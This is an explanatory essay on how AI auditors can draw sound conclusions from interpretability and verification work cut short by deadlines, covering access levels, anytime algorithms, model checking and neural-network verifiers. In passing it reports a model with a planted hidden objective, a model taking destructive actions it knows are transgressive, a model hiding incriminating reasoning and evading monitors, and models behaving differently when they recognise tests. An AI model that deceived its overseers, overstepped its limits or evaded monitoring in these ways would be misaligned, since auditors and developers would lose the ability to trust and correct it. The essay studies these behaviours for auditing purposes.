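# How auditors should act on incomplete interpretability evidence when time runs out

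## What an interrupted interpretability audit is

A pre-deployment audit investigates an AI model to inform the decision whether to release it. In most audits, the auditor studies the model's behaviour by giving it questions and tasks and judging the answers. An interpretability audit also examines the computation that produces the answers, because a model can behave well for the wrong reasons, such as having recognised that it is being tested. Interpretability evidence means findings about how a model produces its behaviour, drawn at least partly from its internal computation. Collecting this evidence takes time, and an audit is interrupted when a deadline forces the auditor to report before finishing the analysis and answering the audit's question.

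### Who audits, and what they can inspect

Developers do much of the work themselves. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with that model, the company ran "blocking" alignment evaluations, and wider internal use of the model had to wait for them. Independent organisations such as Apollo Research and METR also test models, by agreement with the developer. One reason to want outside testers, according to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), is that internal auditors may go easy on a model to avoid seeming to slow their colleagues down. Apollo was setting itself up as an external auditor at the time, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters offer it some support, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites them as a case of too much self-certification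 under commercial pressure.

Governments also test models, chiefly through Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A growing share of the testing is automated. Developers and outside evaluators use tools such as Petri, in which one AI model plays out scenarios to probe another for misbehaviour, and the findings go directly into system cards, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes.

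What these auditors can learn depends on the access the developer gives them. The usual terms for kinds of access come from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal activations, and can retrain the model to see what it is capable of. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. They also describe a setup in which the auditor can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights, which removes much of the security objection to white-box work.

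Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access through the developer's API, and access to model internals was highly limited. The companies that built the leading models have therefore done most of the interpretability audits of them.

### What the evidence looks like

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Training sets the model's weights, which determine how each layer's activations produce the next layer's. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that splits the activations into many features. They then try to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A probe is a simpler tool that researchers train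 to classify activations by one chosen property, such as whether a statement is true.

SAE features and probes show what information is present at some point in the model, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, auditors use steering, in which they change an internal representation, for example by switching a feature off, and observe the effect. In circuit tracing, they try to map a circuit, which is a group of connected features or components that together carry out some step of the computation.

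Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives an example from an exercise in which teams had to uncover an objective that colleagues had planted in a model. The objective was to please reward models, the AI graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model had learned, falsely, that these graders favour chocolate in any recipe, so it put chocolate in an omelette. A search of the training data for similar text turned up only more recipes. But the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about the biases of reward models, as well as the expected ones about cooking. By switching the features about biases on and off, the researchers established that they were causing the model to add chocolate.

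An auditor who ran out of time after reading the recipe could have reported only that something was odd. After listing the active features, the auditor would have had good reason to suspect a cause, but only the steering experiment established it.

Developers now report findings of this kind about models they release. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while acting, that the actions are transgressive. Someone observing only the model's behavior could see these actions but might not detect the awareness.

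### Three verdicts and two errors

An auditor checks for stated problems, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to sabotage code. An alarm is the verdict that the auditor has found a specific problem. An all-clear is the verdict that a stated kind of problem is absent, or rare enough for the purpose at hand. The verdict is inconclusive if the evidence supports neither. One audit can produce several verdicts, since the evidence may settle one question and leave another open.

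A false alarm is a report of a problem that the model does not have, and a miss is an all-clear on a model that does have the problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "false positive" and "false negative" for similar ideas, but its "false negative" is broader and covers every dangerous capability that goes undetected, whatever the auditor then reports. The narrower definition of a miss suits an interrupted audit better because it distinguishes an auditor who found nothing and said so from one who found nothing and declared the model safe.

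An inconclusive verdict avoids both errors, so it is the comfortable choice for an auditor. It is harder on whoever decides about the release, because they still have to make that decision on time. A developer who treats "inconclusive" as "nothing found, go ahead" has in effect given the all-clear that the auditor withheld.

### Four ways for evidence to be incomplete

Coverage is the share of inputs, model components or hypotheses that the audit examined before it stopped. Auditors can test only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, and they choose which ones to try by rules of thumb. Casper and colleagues note that black-box tests have for this reason proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. Looking inside the model only partly solves this problem, because activations exist only for inputs that someone has run.

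An audit can also leave parts of the model unexamined. An SAE describes the activations at the place in the network where researchers trained it, and a probe reads one property at one location. Some newer tools cover more of the model. In the experiments of *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited medical models with planted biases. One of its tools, the Jacobian lens, translates the activations at every layer into words from the model's vocabulary. Each request for a white-box readout used two of the agent's turns, which left fewer for asking the model questions. Human auditors also have to divide limited time between examining a model's internals and questioning it.

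A subtler gap is having tested too few hypotheses, because an auditor with plenty of data can still misread it. One of Anthropic's teams found the features about reward-model biases by prompting the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features that activated. The researchers at first thought the method had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. Later they tested a simpler explanation, that the prompt resembled the relevant training documents, and found that searching the training data by similarity of meaning turned up those documents just as well. Anthropic still concluded from the omelette example that SAEs do more than search. But if the work had ended before anyone tested the simpler explanation, the published account would have credited the tool with more than this result could support.

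Finally, an auditor may find something they cannot explain. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its own chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before answering) and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The company released the model while still investigating what these results implied. This evidence is behavioural, but interpretability auditors face the same problem whenever they find a worrying feature and no one has yet tested what it does.

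Progress in one of these areas does little to advance the others. Testing ten thousand more inputs will not give auditors a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, and fully explaining one circuit does not explain the remaining layers.

### Limits of time, of access and of tools

Any of these gaps can have more than one cause, and the cause matters because it determines whether waiting would help.

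Time is the simplest constraint. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out commitments for developers of general-purpose models, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, enough to design, debug, run and analyse them. Evaluators have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues record that Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack the time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. They base this judgement on published evaluation reports and talks with experts, not on a controlled comparison. It also assumes that staffing stays the same, so that a longer window means more hours of expert work. During a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model,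 so that the version under audit differs more from the one the public will get.

From outside, a shortage of access can look the same as a shortage of time. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new ones from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. During that period the testers had time but no model to test. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the country would be able to test the latest models, but also that anyone who relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

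Having only partial access can also limit an audit as much as having none. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that, before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. AISI had therefore not verified the configuration released to users, whatever it had learned about earlier ones. Under professional standards for internal auditors, an auditor with less than some minimum of access can offer only limited assurance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies this rule to AI companies.

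Some tools would fail however much time the auditor had. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark built from models with known decision rules, which give faithful explanations of their decisions, misleading ones or none. An AI agent sees ten queries with the model's responses, sometimes with white-box readouts as well, and has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. When the explanations were faithful, asking the model for them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were misleading or absent, the best methods, which use gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affects the output, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing helped little. The benchmark did not test whether more time would help, but white-box access helped only when the readout isolated the features that drove the decision, and spending longer on a readout that does not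 isolate them is unlikely to change that. The omelette example shows that SAEs can sometimes isolate these features, but an auditor on a deadline will usually not know in advance whether they will.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, sets a similar limit. If the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, another month of unrealistic tests only measures its test behavior more precisely. More time also can't reveal the effects of a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model in use, if the auditor examines only the bare model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum and left another's unchanged.

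Extra days help an auditor who is short of time, but not one who lacks access. They help an auditor with inadequate tools only if someone uses them to build better ones.

### Which conclusions survive

When an audit is interrupted, the auditor has to decide which conclusions survive and which action they justify. A conclusion survives if the unfinished work could not overturn it, or could do so only with a small, stated probability. Narrowly worded conclusions are more likely to survive, so "these features caused this behaviour on these inputs" may stand when "the model has no hidden objective" does not. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions fail. For a system under constant revision, that can happen within days or weeks. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made a related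 correction to the system card, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The choice of action depends not only on the audit's conclusion but also on how bad it would be to miss a problem, what would be lost by delaying, and whether there is an option between full release and none, such as release to a restricted group. An unexplained hint of sabotage might be a reason to hold back a model, whereas strong evidence that the model puts chocolate in omelettes is not.

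Stopping an audit early weakens an all-clear more than an alarm. One confirmed fault can be enough to justify an alarm, no matter how much of the model is left unexamined, but an all-clear depends on everything the auditor didn't examine. The statistics of sequential testing makes this difference precise.

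## Anytime algorithms and interrupted verification

Computer scientists have studied interrupted analysis since the 1980s, at first for robots that have to act before they finish computing. They developed a theory of how to arrange a computation so that stopping it early still leaves a usable answer. In formal verification, a tool tries to prove that a program or neural network can never do a specified wrong thing, and researchers can also say exactly what an unfinished run has established.

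### Answers that improve with time

Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). Their example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The robot first sees each object when the object emerges from behind a partition, and must classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. Analysing the image for longer makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects on it. The robot therefore needs a method that returns an answer whenever it is stopped, and whose answers tend to improve the longer it runs. Dean and Boddy also wanted the method to be quick to suspend and resume, so that the robot could switch between objects.

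Some audit work already has this form. An auditor can estimate how often a model states falsehoods by checking randomly chosen answers one at a time. The auditor can stop after 50 answers with a rough estimate or after 5,000 with a better one.

A performance profile describes how the value of an algorithm's answer grows with computing time. Dean and Boddy set out several shapes, the simplest of which is a straight line, with or without a ceiling. With diminishing returns, each further minute adds no more than the one before. A one-shot profile stays at zero until a fixed time, then jumps to its full value. Reading the texts that activate an SAE's features probably has diminishing returns, since the auditor can start with the most promising features. The steering experiment in the omelette case was closer to one-shot.

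Profiles also help in dividing time between tasks. If every task has diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy's rule gives the next slice of time to whichever task will gain most from it. Suppose an auditor has four hours for two questions. Successive hours would add 8, 4 and 2 points of value on question A, and 5, 4 and 3 on question B. The rule gives two hours to each, for a total of 21 points, which is the most possible. But the rule fails for one-shot tasks. Suppose a third question yields nothing in its first two hours and 20 points in its third. The rule would never give it an hour, although spending three hours on it and one on A would yield 28 points. An auditor who always does what looks most productive in the next hour will tend to neglect experiments that produce results only when complete.

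Dean and Boddy assume that someone knows the profiles and that the value of one answer does not depend on the others. Audit findings often do depend on each other, since a strange feature may suggest which behaviour to test. In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein (1996) surveyed methods for controlling such algorithms and listed properties that make them useful, including that the quality of the current answer should be recognisable while the algorithm runs. An estimate from random samples has this property, because the auditor can calculate its margin of error. A half-traced circuit mostly lacks it, because the auditor would need to know the full mechanism to measure how close the circuit is to it.

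### Contract algorithms and the doubling construction

*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped without warning, from contract algorithms, which must be given their time limit in advance. A contract algorithm may return nothing if stopped before its limit. Programmers still use contract algorithms because they typically need simpler data structures and are easier to build and maintain, as *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) notes. Many audits resemble contract algorithms. A team with ten days may plan to spend eight collecting data and two analysing it. If the deadline moves up to day eight, the team will have data but no findings.

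Russell and Zilberstein showed how to make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly and doubling the time limit on each run. With limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, the runs finish at minutes 1, 3, 7 and 15. If someone stops the work just before minute 15, the 8-minute run has produced nothing and the best available answer comes from the 4-minute run. A team that had known the deadline could have spent almost all 15 minutes on a single run, which is just under 3.75 times as long.

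Later in the sequence, just before a run of length 2^(k+1) finishes, the elapsed time is just under 2^(k+2) − 1 and the longest completed run has length 2^k. Their ratio is just under 4 − 1/2^k, which approaches 4 as k grows but never reaches it. So once the first run is complete, the longest completed run is always at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time. The worst-case ratio is called the acceleration ratio, because a processor four times as fast would make up for the loss.

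Growth rates other than doubling do worse. If each run is b times as long as the last, the ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 when b is 2 and 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) proved that no sequence of runs on a single processor has a ratio below 4. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) states that, under mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach 4.

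A team that roughly knows its deadline can choose the length of the first run to suit it. If it expects to stop at minute 30, it can use runs of 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, which finish exactly then. It would have a 16-minute answer, a loss of a factor of 1.9. If the deadline came a minute early, it would have only the 8-minute answer, which is still within the guaranteed factor of 4. It therefore makes sense to plan for a run to finish slightly before the expected deadline. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) gives schedules for more complicated forecasts, such as a probability distribution over deadlines.

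In an audit, the doubling construction means doing a small study first, with its own analysis and conclusion, and then a larger one. This is most useful when the deadline is uncertain, for instance because the testers could lose access to the model. If the deadline is fixed, a single full-length study is better.

The guarantee covers the length of the completed run, not the quality of its answer. Suppose an analysis needs at least ten hours to find anything. A team that starts with a one-hour run, doubles the length each time, and is stopped after 14 hours will have completed nothing longer than a four-hour run and will have no findings. But the factor of 4 assumes that every run starts from nothing. Human auditors remember what they learned in the small study and can reuse its code in the larger one, so their loss should usually be smaller.

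### Deciding when to stop

Sometimes the auditor can choose when to stop. The standard rule is to stop when the expected gain from more computation falls below the loss from further delay. If successive hours are expected to add 40, 20, 10 and 5 points of value, and each hour of delay loses 8 points, the auditor should stop after the third hour. As with dividing time between tasks, looking only one hour ahead gives the wrong answer for one-shot work, so the auditor has to compare stopping now with stopping at each later time.

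The hard part is estimating the gain. In *Monitoring the Progress of Anytime Problem-Solving* (1996), Hansen and Zilberstein developed a method for estimating it while the algorithm runs. Their method accounts for how much the algorithm's performance varies, how the value of a solution changes with time, how accurately the monitor can judge the current answer's quality, and the resources monitoring uses. All four matter in an audit. Writing up interim results takes hours away from analysis, and an auditor's estimate of quality may be wrong. For example, the Anthropic researchers who at first overestimated what their SAE result had shown might reasonably have expected little from another day of work.

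A stopping rule of this kind says when more work is a poor investment. It doesn't say what the completed work has proved.

### What an interrupted model checker has proved

A model checker searches a program's reachable states for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it can stop immediately and report it. If time runs out first, what it has proved depends on how it organised the search.

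Bounded model checking organises verification by the number of steps. The tool encodes whether the program can reach a fault within k steps as a logical formula and gives it to a solver. If the solver shows that no fault is possible, the tool increases k and tries again. If time runs out while the tool is working on k = 21, it has already proved that no fault can occur within 20 steps, and no later discovery about the program can overturn that. The proof does not cover step 21, however. For example, a counter that overflows on its 256th increment passes every check up to 255. The bounded result becomes a complete proof only if someone can show that every reachable state lies within k steps of the start, which is often impractical for large programs.

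A checker can also describe the part of the program it has covered. Beyer and colleagues proposed this in *Conditional Model Checking* (2012) because ordinary model checkers that ran out of time or memory reported nothing about the work they had done. A conditional model checker outputs a condition under which the program is verified. For example, it might finish checking the normal and standby modes of software that controls a pump, but get stuck on some arithmetic in emergency mode. It can then report that the software has no fault as long as it never enters emergency mode. A second checker, perhaps one better at arithmetic, can take this condition as input and examine only emergency mode. In the paper's experiments, passing conditions along a chain of checkers verified programs that the individual checkers could not verify alone.

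A condition like this helps the person deciding whether to release a product as well as the next auditor. If the pump is safe without emergency mode, the manufacturer could ship it with that mode disabled, and the proof would apply to the product as shipped. That works only if someone can enforce the condition. A developer can't enforce a condition such as "the model behaves well on inputs similar to those in the audit" without a precise definition of "similar".

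If the search consists of a long list of test scenarios, their order matters. Mancini and colleagues developed a method for testing systems that combine software with physical equipment. A simulator runs every scenario exactly once, in random order. At any moment, the method gives an upper bound on what they call the omission probability, the chance that a fault lies in a scenario not yet simulated.

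The bound comes from the case where exactly one of N scenarios would reveal a fault. If n scenarios have run without a fault, the chance that this one has not yet come up is 1 − n/N. If several would reveal a fault, the chance that none of them has come up is smaller. So after 900 of 1,000 scenarios, the omission probability is at most 10%. If five of the 1,000 would reveal a fault, the chance of missing all five after 500 runs would be only about 3%.

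Running the scenarios in a fixed order gives no such guarantee, because all the faults might be at the end of the list. Shuffling the list takes almost no effort, and an auditor who may be interrupted has good reason to do it. The bound is the probability that testing in a random order would have missed a fault that exists, not the probability that a system that has passed 900 tests is faulty. It covers only the scenarios on the list. It also assumes that a faulty scenario fails every time it runs, whereas a language model may give a harmful answer to the same prompt one time in fifty.

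For systems that involve chance, a verifier may have to calculate the probability of a fault. A good way to make this calculation interruptible is to keep a lower and an upper bound on that probability. Suppose the tool has explored possible histories of the system with a total probability of 90%, and those that end in a fault have a total probability of 2%. The probability of a fault is then at least 2% and at most 12%, which would be the answer if every unexplored history ended in a fault. More time narrows the interval, and the true value is inside it whenever the tool stops.

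An interrupted calculation that gives only a lower bound can be badly misleading. Suppose a machine has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step and runs until it fails, so it is certain to fail eventually. A tool that adds up the probability of failure step by step gets 0.1% after one step and just under 0.2% after two. If it is set to stop when a step changes the answer by less than 0.1 percentage points, it stops there and reports about 0.2%. An upper bound would have shown the problem, since 99.8% of the probability was still unresolved. Auditors can make the same mistake if they stop because the last few days turned up nothing new. The findings may have stopped changing because the work is nearly complete, or because it is progressing very slowly.

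### Branch and bound on a neural network

Verifiers for neural networks take a region of inputs and ask whether any input in it produces a forbidden output. The region might contain every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the forbidden output might be any label except the right one. The leading tools use a method called branch and bound, which Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe for networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The method works as follows:

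1. The tool tries to find a counterexample, an input in the region that gives the forbidden output. If it succeeds, the run ends.
2. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the whole region. The bounds are cheap but pessimistic, so they may allow outputs that the network never produces. If even these bounds exclude the forbidden output, the property is proved.
3. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem into two branches. It may cut the input region in two, or take one ReLU neuron and treat its positive and negative cases separately.
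4. It repeats the process on each branch. The run ends when it finds a counterexample or has proved every branch safe.

A very small network shows why splitting helps. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the network's safety margin be 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where a negative margin is a fault. The smallest margin is 0.5, so the network is safe. But a tool that bounds each neuron separately treats both as if they could equal 1 at once, so it can prove only that the margin is at least −0.5. If the tool splits the input range at zero, one neuron is zero in each branch, and the lower bound rises to 0.5 in both, which proves the network safe. The earlier negative bound was due to an imprecise calculation, not a fault in the network.

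Verifying a larger network can take an enormous number of splits. Verification is NP-complete even for simple properties, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Tools therefore run with a time limit, and many runs reach it.

Suppose a verifier has divided an input range into eight equal regions. When time runs out, it has proved six of them safe and found no counterexample in the other two. The auditor can state with certainty that no input in the six regions causes a fault. If the auditor also calls the network "75% verified", the figure is the share of the input range that the proof covers, but readers may mistake it for the chance that the network is safe. The chance that the whole range is safe depends on what the auditor believed beforehand and on where faults tend to be.

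For example, suppose the auditor began with a 10% probability that the range contains a fault, and assumed that the fault would be in just one of the eight regions, each equally likely. Suppose also that the difficulty of proof is unrelated to faults. Proving six regions safe removes three-quarters of the initial 10%, leaving 2.5 points for a fault and 90 for a safe network. The probability that the network is safe is then 90/92.5, or about 97%. If the auditor had begun with a 50% probability of a fault, it would be 80%.

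These figures are probably too favourable, because regions differ in difficulty. Bounds that take little compute settle the regions where the network has a large margin of safety, so the regions left over tend to have small margins. If faults occur only in the regions that are hardest to prove, proving the six easy ones is no evidence about the other two, and an auditor who began at 90% confidence is still at 90%. If verification also runs out of time more often on faulty networks than on safe ones, confidence should fall.

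The percentage of regions verified is unreliable even as a measure of progress. If the tool has proved six of eight regions and splits each of the two open ones in half, it now has six of ten. The percentage falls from 75% to 60%, although all six proofs still hold.

The six proofs remain useful after the time limit. Elsaleh and colleagues showed that a branch proved safe for one question is also safe for any narrower question about the same network, such as one about a smaller range of inputs. Verifiers normally discard this information and start each run from scratch. Saving it made sequences of related runs up to 1.9 times as fast. One of their three applications was finding a minimal sufficient explanation, which requires running the verifier many times. The proofs do not carry over to a wider range of inputs or to a different network. If the developer retrains the model after the interruption,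 the auditor has to start again or show that the change does not affect the result.

### How often verifiers run out of time

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran three leading verifiers with a limit of ten minutes per query in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. Each query was to determine whether small changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. The table gives the share of queries that each verifier left undecided on six of the paper's eleven benchmarks, calculated from the paper's counts of solved queries.

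| Network and images | Queries | αβ-CROWN | VeriNet | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 980 | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Fully connected network ("5 100"), handwritten digits | 960 | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 500 | 16% | 29% | not run |
| CIFAR-100 residual network | 500 | 28% | 44% | not run |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 50% | not run | not run |
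| Oval21 convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 58% | 68% | 60% |

The last four rows are deliberately difficult, because the selection rules left out images for which simple methods already gave an answer. The second row is more informative about what a timeout means. On the same network and the same 960 images, Oval left more than half the queries open, while αβ-CROWN left a tenth open. αβ-CROWN therefore answered at least 438 of the queries on which Oval timed out, within the same time limit. An auditor who had only Oval and took its timeouts as a sign of a fragile network would have mistaken a limit of the tool for a property of the network.

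These networks are also tiny. Kaulen and colleagues took their vision transformers from a benchmark whose models have at most 76,000 parameters, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), while large language models have billions. The questions were narrow, each concerning small changes to a single image, while an auditor may want to know whether a model has a hidden objective. Nobody can yet give such a question to a branch-and-bound tool, so for now auditors can mainly borrow verification's way of reporting partial results.

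Time limits are usually short. In the 2026 competition, the main track allowed each tool 132.2 hours for 3,373 queries, an average of 141 seconds per query. The people who proposed each benchmark set its limits, which averaged about half a minute on one benchmark for control systems and 20 minutes on one for a large image classifier. A timeout in the competition therefore often means that a tool could not resolve a query in a couple of minutes. Tools are also getting easier to build. The second-place verifier, vibecheck, took two months to build with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

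The scoring rules strongly discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or an answer of "unknown" scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of 10p − 150(1 − p), so it beats "unknown" only if p is above 93.75%. Auditors rarely face such an explicit penalty for a wrong all-clear, and developers who want to release a model may prefer a confident answer.

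SobolBox, one of the entrants, uses a less strict standard. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs for a fault, and can report that a property holds if the outputs it has found stay within the permitted range. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range of outputs may be wider than the range found. Much interpretability evidence is unsound in the same way. It can still be good evidence, but an interrupted audit should list it separately from proofs.

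The competition also treats alarms and all-clears differently when tools disagree. The organisers usually don't know the right answer independently, so they ask the tool that reports a fault for a counterexample and run the network on it. If the fault appears, they accept the alarm. A claim that no fault exists has no equally simple check, and a wrong one may go unpunished if no other tool finds a counterexample. Checking an alarm can also be difficult because computers round numbers slightly differently, so an input very close to the boundary can produce a fault on one system and not on another. Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample to satisfy the original specification exactly before they use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

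### Ending hopeless runs early

A verifier spends much of its time on runs that will never finish. On the Oval21 benchmark, αβ-CROWN used about 50 hours of GPU time, and 290 of its 500 queries ended without an answer. Kaulen and colleagues tried to recognise such runs early and stop them.

Their method pauses the verifier every ten seconds and collects facts about its progress. Some are fixed from the start, such as the verifier's first bounds and the number of neurons that could be either positive or zero. Others change during the run, such as the number of branches, the depth of the tree and the current bounds. A classifier trained on earlier runs uses these facts to predict whether the verifier will finish within ten minutes. If the classifier's confidence in a timeout exceeds 99%, the method ends the run and records the result as "unknown". Each ten-second checkpoint has its own classifier,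 and the researchers trained a separate set of classifiers for each combination of verifier and benchmark. They tested the method by replaying recorded runs held out of the training data.

Among runs that lasted more than ten seconds, the classifiers identified an average of 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished. A later version of the study, in König (2025), *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, reports 85% of timeouts identified. Total running time fell by 64%, while the number of solved queries changed little. On CIFAR-100, for example, αβ-CROWN solved 360 queries instead of 361 and took a fifth of the time. These savings do not account for the time spent on the full-length runs that supplied the training data.

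Some failures don't show up in the averages. On the Marabou benchmark, the classifiers for VeriNet wrongly stopped 53% of the late-finishing runs. Very few runs there finished after the first ten seconds, so the classifiers had little training data, and the loss was small in absolute terms, with 168 queries solved instead of 176. Lowering the confidence threshold saves time but wrongly stops more runs. At a 50% threshold, αβ-CROWN needed only 4% of the usual time on CIFAR-100 but solved 18 fewer queries.

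The share of branches already proved was a modest predictor of whether a run would finish. For αβ-CROWN, the number of branches and the current lower bound mattered more, but for VeriNet the share was among the most useful predictors. So "75% verified" means different things with different tools, even when it is used only to predict a timeout.

A predicted timeout is a prediction about how the verifier will perform on this query with this time limit, not about whether the network is safe. The classifiers learned to separate solved queries from unsolved ones, and "solved" covers both a proof of safety and a counterexample. Networks with small margins of safety may well produce more timeouts, but to use a timeout as evidence of a fault, an auditor would have to run a sample of the unfinished queries for much longer and see how they came out.

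The prediction also does not show how much more time would be enough. Kaulen and colleagues tried to predict running times from the information available after ten seconds, but concluded that the results did not generalise well enough to be useful. An auditor can therefore learn from the method that the present budget is probably too small, but not whether doubling it would help.

How far to trust the prediction depends on how common timeouts are. At the average rates of 84% and 5%, if half of the runs still going after ten seconds would time out, about 94% of the runs that the method stops would have timed out anyway. If only a tenth would time out, the figure is 65%, so about one stopped run in three would have produced an answer. An auditor examining a new kind of model would have to let many runs continue to the time limit to find out which case applied.

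The prediction does justify moving the remaining hours to questions the tool may be able to answer. The auditor can record the query as inconclusive and keep the branches already proved. Abandoned queries have to stay in the final count. Suppose that out of 100 queries an auditor proves 70 safe, finds faults in 5 and abandons 25. The share that is actually safe is between 70% and 95%. Dropping the abandoned queries would give 70 out of 75, or 93%. That figure is close to the upper limit, and it assumes that the queries too hard to settle are safe as often as those the tool could settle.

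## What an unfinished explanation of a model still proves

An explanation identifies why a model gave a particular output. Finding one, like verifying a model, can take longer than the auditor has. Some explanations consist of separate statements that a tool proves one at a time, so any statements proved before a run is interrupted remain valid. Problems usually arise when someone summarises an incomplete set of these statements.

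### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

A sufficient explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of input features that, if held fixed, guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take. The full set of features always qualifies, so the useful explanations are minimal ones, which lose the guarantee if any feature is removed.

Suppose a classifier has five features, each either on or off. It answers yes if features 1 and 2 are both on, or 1 and 3, or 4 and 5, and no otherwise. When all five features are on, the yes answer has three minimal sufficient explanations: {1,2}, {1,3} and {4,5}.

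A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the answer if their values changed. Here {1,4} is one, because turning off features 1 and 4 makes a yes impossible. The others are {1,5}, {2,3,4} and {2,3,5}. A contrastive explanation always shares a feature with every sufficient explanation, because otherwise the sufficient explanation would still guarantee the answer.

No single feature is a contrastive explanation in this example. If an auditor turned the features off one at a time, the classifier would still output yes each time, and the auditor might conclude that none of them mattered. The same can happen inside a language model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. If two components feed an OR gate, switching off only one doesn't stop the signal, because the other still carries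 it.

### Stopping while shrinking a set

The usual way to find a minimal sufficient explanation is deletion, which starts with all the features and tests them one by one. It deletes a feature if the other remaining features still guarantee the output, and keeps it otherwise.

In the example, the procedure can delete feature 1 and then feature 2, because features 4 and 5 still guarantee a yes. If time runs out there, {3,4,5} remains. This set is sufficient, and no further work can change that. But it is not minimal, because feature 3 is unnecessary and one more check would have removed it.

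An auditor could therefore wrongly report that the answer depends on feature 3 as well as 4 and 5. Calling the deleted features irrelevant would also be wrong. Feature 1 belongs to two of the three minimal explanations, and the procedure deleted it only because other features were enough without it. Finishing the run would correct the first mistake by removing feature 3, but it would not correct the second, because the result, {4,5}, still omits feature 1. If the procedure had tested the features in the opposite order, it would have returned {1,2}.

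A deletion that fails once will also fail later. If {3,4,5} is no longer sufficient without feature 4, then no smaller set drawn from it is sufficient without feature 4 either. An interrupted auditor can therefore list each feature as deleted, confirmed or untested, and say that the confirmed and untested features together are sufficient.

For a neural network, each check is a verification query, often answered by branch and bound, and it may time out. The explanation tool *VeriX* (2022) can use a verifier that sometimes fails to reach an answer, as long as its proofs are always correct. If the verifier returns "unknown", the tool keeps the feature, so the explanation remains sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

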